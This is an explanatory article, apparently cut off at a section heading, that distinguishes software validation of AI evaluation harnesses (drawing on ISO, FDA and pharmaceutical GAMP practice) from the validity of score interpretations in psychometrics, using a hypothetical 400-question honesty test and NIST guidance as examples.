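# Validated software and valid scores: two meanings of "validation" in AI evaluation

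## What "validated" means for software and for test scores

The statement "the evaluation was validated" in a report on an AI model can mean several different things. An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model questions or tasks, grades the responses and turns the grades into a score. The statement may mean only that the software ran correctly and computed the score as designed. It may instead mean that experts reviewed the questions and confirmed the answer key, or that an automatic grader agreed with human graders on a sample of responses. Sometimes it makes the much larger claim that the score measures the quality it is named after, such as honesty or reasoning ability.

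Two older fields gave the word its precise meanings. In the manufacture of medicines, to validate a computerized system is to show with documented evidence that it is fit for its stated use. In psychological and educational testing, validity concerns whether a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. People who evaluate AI models borrow from both fields and do not always say which. (Machine-learning engineers have a further habit of their own: a "validation set" is data they keep out of training in order to compare versions of a model. That has little to do with either tradition.)

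The software is the evaluation harness, which gives an AI model test items (single questions or tasks), records and grades the responses, and computes a score.

### Verification and validation of software

Engineers distinguish validation from verification, and their usual source is ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary of quality management. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, repeats the definition from the 2015 edition: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The companion entry, Electropedia's *validation* (2024), begins with the same words but requires confirmation "that the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The year matters when quoting these definitions because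 ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced the 2015 edition after a technical revision.

Verification and validation differ in which requirements they consider. In the final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and a "specified requirement" as one that someone has stated, for example in a document. Verification therefore checks a product against specified requirements, while validation checks it against the needs of its use, which may include some that nobody wrote down. According to Electropedia's notes, verification provides confidence that engineers built the system correctly, and validation provides confidence that they built the correct system.

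Suppose a harness's specification counts an empty response as a wrong answer. A harness that scores empty responses this way passes verification. But a dropped network connection can also produce an empty response, and a user who wants to know how often the model errs needs to distinguish dropped connections from the model's errors. The code correctly implements a wrong specification, which proper validation should catch.

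*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software in and around medical devices, is clearer on this point than the ISO wording. It describes verification as evidence that the output of each phase of development meets the requirements for that phase. It defines validation as showing, through examination and objective evidence, that the specifications for the software match what users need and what they intend to do with it, and that the software can consistently fulfil the requirements built into it. Validation therefore requires evidence that the specification suits the user, as well as evidence that the code matches the specification.

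FDA also acknowledges that many software engineering articles and textbooks use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, so the word alone doesn't tell a reader which is meant. Besides testing, developers inspect code and documents and walk through designs. Nobody can test forever, and FDA admits that "it is hard to know how much evidence is enough". Developers build up confidence in the software, and the level they need depends on how much harm a failure could do.

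Software validation usually relies on two documents. The intended use states what the system is for, and engineers validate the system against it. The user requirements specification lists what the user needs the system to do, in terms that someone can check, such as "counts every item exactly once" rather than "handles scores well."

### Where computerized system validation came from

Computerized system validation, or system validation for short, took much of its vocabulary from manufacturing. A drug maker cannot test every tablet because many of the tests destroy the tablet, so it has to show that its process consistently makes good ones. FDA set out terms for this in a 1987 guideline on process validation. By its own account, the agency and industry then spent many years trying to understand software validation in the same terms.

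Anyone can copy a program exactly, so most of its faults come from its design and from later changes. FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those, the defect came from a change made after the software's first release. Figures like these help explain why regulators use the phrase "validated state". A company has to keep a system validated as it changes, because a certificate from two versions ago is not much use.

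For medicines, the main European text is Annex 11 of the EU guide to Good Manufacturing Practice, the rules for making medicines. Its last revision took effect in 2011, according to *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025), a post by the consultancy Clinical Pathways. A new draft appeared on 7 July 2025 with three months for comment, according to *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates align their standards. PIC/S has since announced other changes to its manufacturing guide but not the adoption of this draft, so the 2011 text probably still applies. Under the draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a manufacturer should validate a computerized system before using it and keep it validated throughout its life. The draft describes documented requirements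 as "the very basis for system qualification and validation".

In the United States, Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the manufacturing rules for medicines, and Part 11 covers electronic records and signatures. According to FDA's summary of Part 11, a company must validate the systems that hold such records to ensure that those systems are accurate and reliable, consistently perform as intended, and can detect invalid or altered records.

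Companies also work from GAMP 5, an industry guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering that has no legal force of its own. The GAMP community dates from 1991, GAMP 5 from 2008 and its second edition from July 2022. In *GAMP 5 update*, Wakeham, Vuolo-Schuessler and Ferrell (2022), who are members of GAMP's own committees, sharply criticize their industry for often turning validation projects into documentation exercises, "more befitting a grammar exercise" than a support for regulated work. They want people to focus on the intended use and to scale the effort to the risks for patients, products and data. The newest American guidance, FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), again written for medical devices, likewise limits the burden of validation to what the risk requires. An AI evaluator who borrows from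 this tradition should use its recent version, in which extensive documentation alone doesn't show that software is validated.

### Constructs, criteria and the validity of scores

Psychologists came to validity from a different problem. They wanted to measure things such as anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, so they could not compare a score with the real quantity. Sometimes they can check the score against a criterion, an outcome observed independently of the test. For example, an employer can test applicants and see a year later whether the high scorers do the job better. For anxiety, no single outcome is enough to show that a test is valid.

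Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl dealt with that harder case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They defined a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and show in their test performance. Researchers can't observe the attribute directly, so they rely on a theory to infer it. If a test measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an exam and agree better with other measures of anxiety than with measures of vocabulary. Each prediction that holds supports reading the score as anxiety. If one fails, the test or the theory may be wrong, and it may take more work to find out which. Construct validity is the degree to which one can read scores as measures of the named construct.

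Reliability is a more modest property, the consistency of scores across repetitions, items or graders, whatever the scores measure. A script that counts the letters in each of a model's responses and reports the total as "honesty" will return the same number every time it is run on the same responses. It is perfectly consistent as a grader, but its scores have nothing to do with honesty. The word "reliability" also differs in meaning between the two fields. FDA uses it to require, roughly, that a records system work dependably, while psychologists use it to mean that repeated measurements agree.

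Samuel Messick's chapter "Validity" (1989) widened the idea. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores, so a check against a criterion became one kind of evidence among several. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, has a plainer version: validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for their proposed uses. Strictly speaking, on this account nobody can validate a test. One validates a particular reading of its scores for a particular purpose, and the same arithmetic test may be good evidence of what a class learned this term and poor evidence of who should train as an engineer. (Some theorists reject this and treat validity as a property of the test itself.)

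In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply these ideas to AI. They present evaluation as a problem of inference and object to treating it as purely an engineering task, in which one collects a dataset, computes a metric and publishes a number. One of their examples is a "reasoning" benchmark that tests only factual recall. Improving the harness would not make that benchmark measure reasoning. The borrowed terms need some care, because Cronbach and Meehl wrote about people. For a language model, the evidence would also have to show that the model has something stable enough to call honesty.

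### What exactly did somebody validate?

Asking what is being validated clears up much of the confusion. It may be the AI system under test. Alongside the new Annex 11, PIC/S published a draft Annex 22, with requirements for selecting, training and validating AI models that manufacturers use to make medicines. Validating a model in this sense means showing, with suitable test data, that it performs well enough for its stated intended use.

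Deciding what counts as the system under test takes some thought. Truong and Koyejo point out that when a model acts over many steps, the score belongs to the model together with its scaffold, the surrounding code that governs how it searches, uses tools and recovers from errors. Some people also call the scaffold a harness, but it is part of the system under test, whereas the evaluation harness is separate code that gives the system its tasks and scores its responses.

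That harness is a separate object, and system validation already covers tools like it. FDA requires device makers to validate development tools that test or monitor the software used in production. The rule does not bind AI developers who run benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies, because a testing tool is itself a system with an intended use and can fail at that use. A harness can work correctly however good or bad the model is, even when the model fails every item.

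Finally, a claim of validation may be about the interpretation of a score, such as "this model reasons well". An interpretation is a statement, so it can't be installed, configured or tested with scripts as software can. It needs a sound harness, since a miscounted score can't support it, and evidence of how the items and grades relate to reasoning.

### An example: 400 unanswerable questions

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer wants to know whether its model admits ignorance and prepares 400 questions that nobody can answer. Some are about people who never existed, and others are about facts that no one recorded, such as what a certain ferryman ate for breakfast one morning in 1840.

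The harness sends the questions to the model one at a time and stores each response. A grading step then marks the response 1 if the model admits that it does not know, and 0 if it does anything else. Writing x₁ for the mark on question 1, x₂ for the mark on question 2 and so on, the harness computes

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₀) / 400

which is the share of the questions on which the model admitted ignorance. Truong and Koyejo describe the data from any evaluation as a response matrix, a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. This evaluation fills a single row with 400 zeros and ones.

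The model scores high, and the developer concludes that it "is honest about the limits of its knowledge". The model is the system under test, the harness is the code that presents the questions, marks the answers and counts the results, and the interpretation is the developer's sentence about honesty. In the published report, the developer adds that "the evaluation was validated".

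## Telling which meaning a standard or report uses

On its own, the developer's statement that "the evaluation was validated" gives a reader nothing to check. Three questions usually bring out what it claims:

1. What object does the author call valid or validated?
2. What evidence does the author offer?
3. What finding would show the claim to be false?

Sometimes the wording shows what was validated. "We validated the harness" is about software, and "the score is a valid measure of honesty" is about an interpretation. "We validated the evaluation" is less clear, because "evaluation" can cover the questions, the code, the grading and the conclusion. The reader then has to look at the evidence. For example, the developer might report running the harness on a stand-in model, a script that returns 400 pre-written responses. If 100 of them admit ignorance, the harness should report 0.25. That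 test checks the marking and the arithmetic, so a reader who finds no other evidence should take "validated" to refer to the software.

The clearest way to tell the meanings apart is to ask what would show the claim to be false. If the harness reports 0.30 for those prepared responses, the claim about the software is false. The claim about honesty can be false even if the software works perfectly. Suppose the model says "I don't know" to everything, including questions about the capital of France. The harness would correctly give it 1.0 on the 400 unanswerable questions, but the model would be denying knowledge it has, so it wouldn't be honest about its limits. If an author can't name any finding that would count against the claim, "validated" expresses only approval.

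The developer could mean any of these things:

| What the developer calls valid | Evidence that bears on it | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for answering customers' questions | Tests under the conditions of that use | The model invents details of products that don't exist |
| The harness | Correct scores on prepared responses | The harness skips some questions without reporting it |
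| The questions | Experts' review of all 400 | The ferryman's diary turns up and records his breakfast |
| The automatic grader | Agreement with human graders on a sample | The grader counts confident guesses as admissions of ignorance |
| The conclusion about honesty | The model's behaviour on answerable questions and in other tests of honesty | The model also denies knowing things that it knows |

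*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, similarly asks evaluators to state a claim explicitly and decide whether it is about a criterion or a construct before validation begins. This helps them choose evidence. "The model will answer 90% of our customers' billing questions correctly" is about a criterion, and an evaluator can check a sample of the answers. No comparable check exists for "the model is honest", which is about a construct.

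### NIST's risk framework and Playbook

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the framework that describes trustworthy AI, has a section headed "Valid and Reliable". A psychologist might expect it to discuss test scores. Instead, NIST opens with the ISO 9000 definition of validation and then warns against deploying AI systems that are "inaccurate, unreliable, or poorly generalized". The object is therefore the AI system. The usual evidence, according to NIST, is "ongoing testing or monitoring that confirms a system is performing as intended", and the claim is false if the system performs badly in its intended use. (The draft Annex 22 for medicines manufacture applies "validation" to AI models in much the same way.)

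NIST also uses an engineering definition of reliability, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". An "item" here is a product or component, not a test question. NIST attributes this definition to "the same standard" as its definition of validation but cites a different one, ISO/IEC TS 5723, so the source is worth checking before copying the definition. NIST is revising the framework, which still cites the 2015 edition of ISO 9000.

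The section doesn't keep entirely to the engineering sense. NIST asks for measures of accuracy that "demonstrate external validity", a term from research methods for whether a result holds outside the conditions of the study. Usage is much more mixed in the Playbook, a companion that suggests actions for carrying out the framework. In its *Measure* chapter, outcome 2.5 requires an organization to show that "the AI system to be deployed" is valid and reliable. Two paragraphs later, NIST discusses proxies, the indicators that developers use for things they cannot observe, such as "fairness, hireability, honesty". It advises teams to show that the indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure, which it calls construct validity. The thing being validated has changed from a system to an indicator, and NIST treats construct validity as one of several "types of validation".

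That change is less careless than it looks, because the two kinds of validation overlap when an AI system's output is itself a measurement. If a company builds a system to score job applicants for "hireability", showing that the system suits its intended use includes showing that the scores mean what the company says they mean. The two kinds of validation are separate for a chatbot that somebody else evaluates, because the chatbot is not the instrument used to measure it.

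The suggested actions under the same outcome mix still more senses. NIST lists construct, internal and external validity as forms of validity to measure, and adds "the use of experimental design principles", which is a method rather than a form of validity. It also recommends ordinary software tests and suggests cross-validation, a statistical technique, for estimating how much results vary. Elsewhere it refers to the "range of system validity", meaning the operating conditions in which people can depend on the system.

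Under outcome 2.3, NIST gives a narrower meaning again, with "validity (false positive rate, false negative rate, etc.)" as an example of a performance criterion. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that a system wrongly marks as positive:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Suppose human graders decide that 100 of the model's 400 responses do not admit ignorance, and the automatic grader marks 5 of those 100 as admissions. Its false positive rate is 5/100, or 5%. This rate is useful evidence about the grader, but not about whether admitting ignorance on these questions shows honesty.

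The Playbook is nevertheless useful to readers interested in the measurement sense. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite outcome 2.5 to support their proposal that institutions justify each claim an AI system leads them to make about a person. They want evidence of construct, internal and external validity, and they argue that predictive accuracy cannot substitute for any of these. Their definition of internal validity differs slightly from the Playbook's. In the Playbook, the term means that other variables have not influenced the relationship under test. Mukundan and colleagues use it for whether the evidence supports the interpretation within the setting studied. They note that this is broader than the usual meaning, a clarification few documents include.

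### NIST's newer drafts

NIST has also tried to separate the terms. Its *Outline* (July 2025) sketches a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It lists "Validation" and "Validity (of a TEVV approach)" as separate terms to define, along with "Reliability (of a TEVV approach)". Validation keeps its ISO 9000 meaning, and NIST's example is an organization that buys an AI system and checks that it "meets its business needs". The evaluator has to know the buyer's use and context, which verification against a specification does not require.

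Validity, by contrast, is a property of the evaluation method. NIST had not yet defined it, but one of its examples shows what the term might cover. If an organization wants to assess the security of an AI system but tests only the model, the findings "would not actually reflect system security", even if the tests are flawless, because they leave out the infrastructure. NIST also describes a trade-off that psychologists would recognize. Measuring a simpler version of a concept may give more reliable results but reduce validity, because it leaves out part of what the evaluator wanted to know.

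NIST says in the outline that people in AI use some key terms differently from people in other fields, and sometimes differently from one another. Its main example is "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it does not mention "validation" at this point. NIST also accepts some double meanings, such as that of "test data", a machine-learning term for inputs that developers kept out of training, as long as readers can tell it apart from testing as an evaluation activity. That is sensible for "test data" but less safe for "validation", because both of its meanings can fit the same sentence.

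The outline was the first step towards a "zero draft", NIST's term for a proposal that it submits to standards bodies for further development. NIST's project page, as updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only an outline for TEVV, although a companion project on documentation had reached an initial public draft. So the distinction between validation and validity is still a proposal, not yet a standard that anyone can claim to comply with.

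Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected to the outline's scope. In comments to NIST that September, Avijit Ghosh and Irene Solaiman wrote that "AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV". They listed other approaches, including benchmarking, exploratory testing, studies of real-world impact and "construct-oriented" measurement of underlying abilities. They also asked NIST to add a subsection on measurement science that covers construct validity. In an earlier submission, Wichita State University and its co-signatories had similarly described TEVV as one of four "schools of thought" in AI testing.

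Part of this dispute is about words. In NIST's outline, "evaluation" is the broad category, and verification and validation are types of evaluation with particular goals, so NIST had not reduced all evaluation to software checks. Hugging Face's request for a clearer line between software testing and AI evaluation is more useful. Hugging Face contrasts software tests, which check deterministic outputs against specifications, with AI evaluation, which has to handle probabilistic behaviour that depends on context. This distinction applies to the model, but the harness is still software and should return the same score each time it processes the same stored responses (unless its grader is itself a language model). An evaluator therefore needs software tests for the harness and AI evaluation for the model.

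NIST's more recent documents on benchmarks treat validity as a property of evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST wrote in the announcement that evaluators have only started to develop consistent ways of making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST accepted comments on the draft until the end of March and invited suggestions for terms to define in the glossary. It does not seem to have published a final version by early October.

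In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the same NIST centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman use "validity" in a sense closer to psychology's. They define construct validity as "whether a testing procedure accurately measures the intended concept or characteristic", and give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at answering maths problems. They later add that validity depends on the context and on the claims that a measurement supports, which is close to Messick's view. They also write about "validation of LLM-as-a-judge", where the object being validated is a language model used to grade responses. A reader skimming for "valid" could confuse these uses, but the nouns that accompany the word make clear which is meant.

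"Reliability" needs the same care, because it can describe an agent or a measurement of the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers NIST findings on "AI agent reliability", which is a property of the agent. An agent that fails half its tasks at random is unreliable in that sense, but an evaluation that reports 50% every time measures it reliably. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, uses the phrase "statistical validity". NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical models for evaluations, so the phrase presumably refers to whether calculations such as margins of error are sound. If the developer's model admits ignorance on 360 of 400 questions, its score is 0.9, and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, treating the questions as a random sample. The developer can then estimate the model's score on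 similar questions, but the calculation would be the same if the score were named "honesty", "caution" or "modesty", so it can't show which of these the score measures.

Guidance may also exclude interpretation. The July guide to running automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-evaluation bodies, places the "interpretation of results" outside its scope. A report that cites the guide may have good evidence about how the evaluator ran the tests, but it would need other support for what the score means.

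In other NIST work, the object is again the AI system. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe an approach to "measuring validity of AI applications" in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The report's glossary (NIST, 2025) defines an application as a system based on generative AI and the "object of ARIA evaluations". In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing assessments. Its abstract presents TEVV as a source of evidence that "systems can effectively meet individual or organizational goals", which is close to fitness for intended use. But the assessments also produce data on "measurement concepts of interest", so someone will still have to argue that the data represent those concepts. NIST invited public comment on the definitions and uses of the TEVV terms until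 6 October.

### The "validation set" in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers commonly divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once at the end to estimate how well the chosen version performs. Some call the validation set the development set, and NIST's Playbook uses that term in a question about "training, development, testing" splits.

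A phrase such as "validation accuracy of 93%" therefore means only that one version did well on the data used to choose it. The figure tends to be slightly too high. Suppose a developer builds five automatic graders, each of which would agree with people on 90% of responses in the long run. On 100 validation responses, chance moves each result by about √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. If the graders' errors are independent, the best of the five will show about 93% on average, although none is better than 90%. The developer picks that one, and its apparent advantage should disappear on the test set.

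Cross-validation reuses the data more economically. The engineer splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times while leaving out a different part each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out:

average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

Cross-validation estimates how well the training method predicts new data of the same kind. It can't show that the labels mean what their name suggests, because every part of the split data contains labels from the same source. Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally that a random split can leave an artefact in both the training and the test data, and the model can then do well without having the competence attributed to it.

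If held-out data helped somebody decide which version to keep, that is validation in the machine-learning sense. The same data could also support a claim of fitness for use, but only if the data represent that use and the developer compares the result with a stated requirement. The word "verified" can mislead in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for AI models, gets its name from human review of the tasks, not from engineering verification.

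### Ambiguous wording and actual conflation

Ambiguity and conflation are different faults. Wording is ambiguous if a reader can't tell which object the author calls valid. An author conflates the two senses when they use evidence about one object as the reason to believe a claim about another, as in "the harness passed all its acceptance tests, so the honesty score is valid". To prove conflation, a reader has to find that inference, marked by "so" or something equivalent, and not just both meanings on the same page.

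By this standard, the NIST documents contain plenty of ambiguity but no clear case of conflation. An organization could run the software tests in the Playbook, skip the work on construct validity and declare its system valid, but NIST doesn't recommend this and lists the two activities separately. The Playbook comes closest to conflation when it uses error rates as examples of "validity", because NIST ties them to "ground truth" without explaining what counts as truth. If the ground truth is a criterion, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, low error rates are proper evidence that the scores predict repayment. If the ground truth stands in for a construct, low error rates may mislead. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which reflect policing and record-keeping as well as offending, so a score that agrees with them does not establish that a person is dangerous.

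More arrest records wouldn't settle the matter either, as Mukundan and colleagues show. Let O stand for everything observed, including the recorded outcomes, and Z for the hidden attribute. A proposed account q of how the two relate gives the joint distribution p(o)q(z | o). Summing this over z gives p(o), whatever q is. Accounts that disagree completely about the hidden attribute can therefore fit the records equally well. To refute one of them, an evaluator needs a different kind of evidence or a well-supported assumption that rules it out.

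*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), comes nearer to drawing a conclusion about evaluation from facts about software. It argues that "because AI systems are a type of software system", approaches to AI TEVV must be a "sub-component" of software TEVV, which helps to ensure that software is "fit for purpose". The premise is true, and much of software testing carries over. The conclusion is too strong if it means that software testing already contains everything an AI evaluation needs, since some evaluations also require an argument about what a score measures. But CISA doesn't claim that a test of software fitness establishes what any score means, so the passage is a plausible source of confusion but not proof of it.

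Missing evidence is much easier to document than conflation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly fewer than half had no reported construct validation, neither a rationale nor empirical evidence. These figures show how often developers leave the meaning of a score unsupported, but not how often they offer a software check in its place.

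Clear cases may be more common in the system cards that developers publish with their models, or in auditors' reports, where authors have a result to defend. A reviewer should look for the mistake in both directions. Suppose the developer runs the 400 questions on several models and finds that the scores rise and fall exactly with experts' ratings of honesty. The developer concludes that the harness works. But the harness has a fault: it skips the last 40 questions and still divides by 400. If each model admits ignorance equally often on the skipped questions and the rest, then

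reported score = 0.9 × correct score

Multiplying every score by 0.9 doesn't change the scores' correlation with the experts' ratings. That correlation is still evidence about what the scores track, but every score in the report is wrong. A test run with a stand-in model that always admits ignorance would have exposed the fault, because the model would have scored 0.9 instead of 1.

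## Validating the evaluation harness as a computerized system

A harness that skips 40 of 400 questions but still divides by 400 produces plausible scores, so people are unlikely to notice the fault from the scores alone. Drug makers have a routine for finding such faults before they rely on a system. They write down what the system is for, turn that into requirements, assess the risks, test the installed system, deal with any problems, release it and control later changes. ISPE's *GAMP 5 Guide*, described earlier, divides a system's life into concept, project, operation and retirement, so the work continues after release.

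FDA's February 2026 guidance on computer software assurance is a good source for deciding how much of this validation to do. It covers software that medical device makers use in production and quality management, including tools that test other software. Device makers must validate this software, but they don't have to follow the guidance. It doesn't cover AI benchmarks, or even the software inside the devices, so an AI developer can borrow the approach only by analogy.

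### Intended use and requirements

The intended use comes first because it determines what counts as a fault. For the 400 unanswerable questions, the developer might write:

The harness sends 400 stored questions to one named version of a language model, marks each response 1 if it admits ignorance and 0 otherwise, and reports the share marked 1. Staff use this figure to compare versions of the model before release.

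The developer deliberately leaves out the word "honesty" because no software test could settle whether the harness measures it. The last sentence also matters because the harm a wrong score can do depends on who acts on it. The developer also needs a written marking rule. Without one, two people could reasonably disagree about how to mark "I don't know, but ferrymen usually ate porridge", and nobody could say whether the harness had marked it correctly.

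Next come the user requirements, which ISPE wants to be "verifiable and objective". The developer settles on five:

1. The harness sends each of the 400 questions to the model once.
2. It stores every response exactly as it arrived, before grading.
3. It records the version of the model that answered.
4. It flags a failed call and does not grade it.
5. The score equals the number of responses marked 1 divided by the total number graded, and the harness reports both numbers.

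Many programs automatically repeat a failed call, which would send a question twice, so the developer here forbids automatic repeats and treats any rerun as a separate step with its own record. Storing the original responses lets somebody grade them again if the marking rule or the grading code turns out to be wrong. The total in the last requirement is 400 only if every call succeeds.

Recording the model version is a minimum. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), also recommends recording the provider, the exact version of the harness code, the prompt templates and the model settings. The guide formally excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and this test is arguably one of them, but the advice on software still applies.

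### Scaling the work to the risk

FDA asks manufacturers to consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable", not just likely ones. A power cut, for example, may be unlikely but is still foreseeable over the life of a system. If a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, FDA calls it a high process risk, and the amount of testing should reflect the possible harm to a patient or user. For other failures, the amount of testing should reflect the possible damage to production or quality management. FDA acknowledges that risk lies on a spectrum but uses these two levels to keep the guidance simple.

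The assessment applies to individual functions, not just to whole programs. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer uses a commercial spreadsheet to record temperatures from a curing process. Checking the supplier and installing the spreadsheet properly may be enough. If the manufacturer adds a formula that calculates statistics for monitoring the process, it may have to validate the formula as well. The functions in a harness also vary widely in importance, since a faulty grader changes the result while a faulty progress display is only a nuisance.

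Human checks also affect the risk. FDA compares two systems that automatically restock materials for production. In one, a qualified person checks the materials before use, and the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other, the software also checks the materials, and the risk is high. If people read all 400 responses before the developer decides whether to release a model, they will probably notice a grading fault. If the developer's release process accepts or rejects the model on the score alone, the same code needs much more testing.

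FDA says that testing tools and other supporting software often carry lower risk, in which case the supplier's records and a proper installation may be enough. It places some debugging tools outside the validation rules. AI developers should be careful about applying this lower standard to an evaluation harness. A harness whose score is used to decide a release more closely resembles one of FDA's high-risk examples, software that determines with little or no human review whether a product is acceptable.

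Once the risk is clear, the developer chooses the kind of testing. In scripted testing, somebody writes down the test cases and expected results beforehand. In unscripted testing, the tester's actions follow no written instructions. FDA accepts both, and describes several unscripted methods:

- In scenario testing, the tester works through realistic sequences of use.
- In error guessing, the tester uses knowledge of past failures to try to cause new ones.
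- In exploratory testing, the tester invents tests while learning how the software behaves, with objectives and pass criteria but no detailed steps.

FDA suggests scripted testing, or a mixture of scripted and unscripted, for high-risk functions, but allows that unscripted testing may sometimes suit them better. This is sensible for a harness, because a script covers only the problems its author thought of. An experienced tester might also try an empty response, one in Welsh, or one that admits ignorance and then gives three pages of invented detail. For the 400 questions, the developer treats everything that affects the score as high risk and writes scripted tests for all five requirements. The developer then sets aside an afternoon for exploratory testing of the grader, and does not test the progress display separately.

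### Installation and the stand-in model

Drug makers traditionally divide the testing into installation, operational and performance qualification. Installation qualification shows that the right software is present in the right environment. The developer checks the versions of the harness and its libraries, confirms that the harness connects to the intended model, and compares the question file with the approved copy. Comparing the two files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, will normally reveal even a one-character difference.

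The specification of the test environment should include its limits on computing resources, because they can affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks for AI agents, under six sets of resource limits. With the model, harness and tasks unchanged, the score was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones. This was partly because the strict setup shut down an agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded its allowance. Very generous limits also let agents use memory-intensive methods, which changed what the test measured. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's approach to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

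Operational qualification tests what the harness does, including what it does when something goes wrong. The developer first makes a traceability table, which links each requirement to at least one test:

| Requirement | Test with the stand-in model | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Each question sent once | It logs the number of every question it receives | Numbers 1 to 400, once each |
| Responses stored unaltered | It returns text with accents, blank lines and odd spacing | Stored text identical to the prepared text |
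| Model version recorded | It gives its version as "test-7" | "test-7" appears in the record |
| Failed calls flagged and not graded | It drops 40 calls and admits ignorance in 306 of the other 360 | 40 flags, 360 grades, 85.0% |
| Score equals count over total | It admits ignorance 260 times in 400 | 85.0% is wrong here; 260/400 = 65.0% |

An empty cell in the table's test column would show that a requirement is untested. When somebody later changes the grader, the table also helps them decide which tests to repeat.

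In the test of the score, the harness must report exactly 65.0%. The stand-in model's responses are fixed, so chance can't explain even a small discrepancy. A result of 259/400, or 64.75%, means that the harness has marked at least one response wrongly. Using 260 admissions, rather than half of the 400, also allows the test to detect reversed marks. With 200 admissions, a harness that reversed every mark would still report the correct score of 50%, but with 260 it would report 35%.

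The total can be right even when individual marks are wrong. A grader that misses five admissions of ignorance and wrongly accepts five invented answers will still count 260, so the developer compares all 400 marks with the expected ones. The percentage can also be right when the harness skips questions. If 26 of the last 40 responses admit ignorance, a harness that skips those 40 and divides by 360 reports 234/360, which is also 65.0%. The log of question numbers would show that they were skipped.

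### What happens when calls fail

Suppose the harness treats every failed call as an empty response, and the grader marks an empty response 0, as if the model had invented an answer. The harness passes the 65.0% test because no calls fail in it. The developer then evaluates a real model that admits ignorance on 85% of the questions, and the connection drops 40 calls. If the model admits ignorance at the same rate on the other 360, that gives 306 admissions, and the harness reports

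306 / 400 = 76.5%

instead of 306/360, or 85.0%. A developer comparing two versions of the model might conclude that the new one had become much worse, when only the network connection had. The test with 40 dropped calls would have caught the fault before release.

Leaving out the failed calls doesn't fully solve the problem, because the missing questions may differ from the rest. Perhaps the longest ones timed out. The model's correct score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.5% (306/400), if it would have admitted ignorance on none of the 40 missing questions, to 86.5% (346/400), if it would have done so on all of them. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the flagged questions and publishing a score only if no more than four are still missing, since four missing responses can change the result by at most one percentage point.

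Failed runs don't always distort a score this much. When Anthropic raised the resource limits to three times the benchmark's specification, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the scores changed by no more than chance could explain. The model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. The dropped calls distorted the score on the 400 questions more because the model would have scored 1 on most of them.

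Faulty error handling can also raise scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prototype in which one model rewrote another's instructions for grading responses. One rewrite replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The grader's output then lacked the expected fields, and the harness silently entered a default score of 3 for every quality it was supposed to measure. Only a human audit found the problem. *Position* (2026) describes a harness that recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two components.

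### Faults that changed published scores

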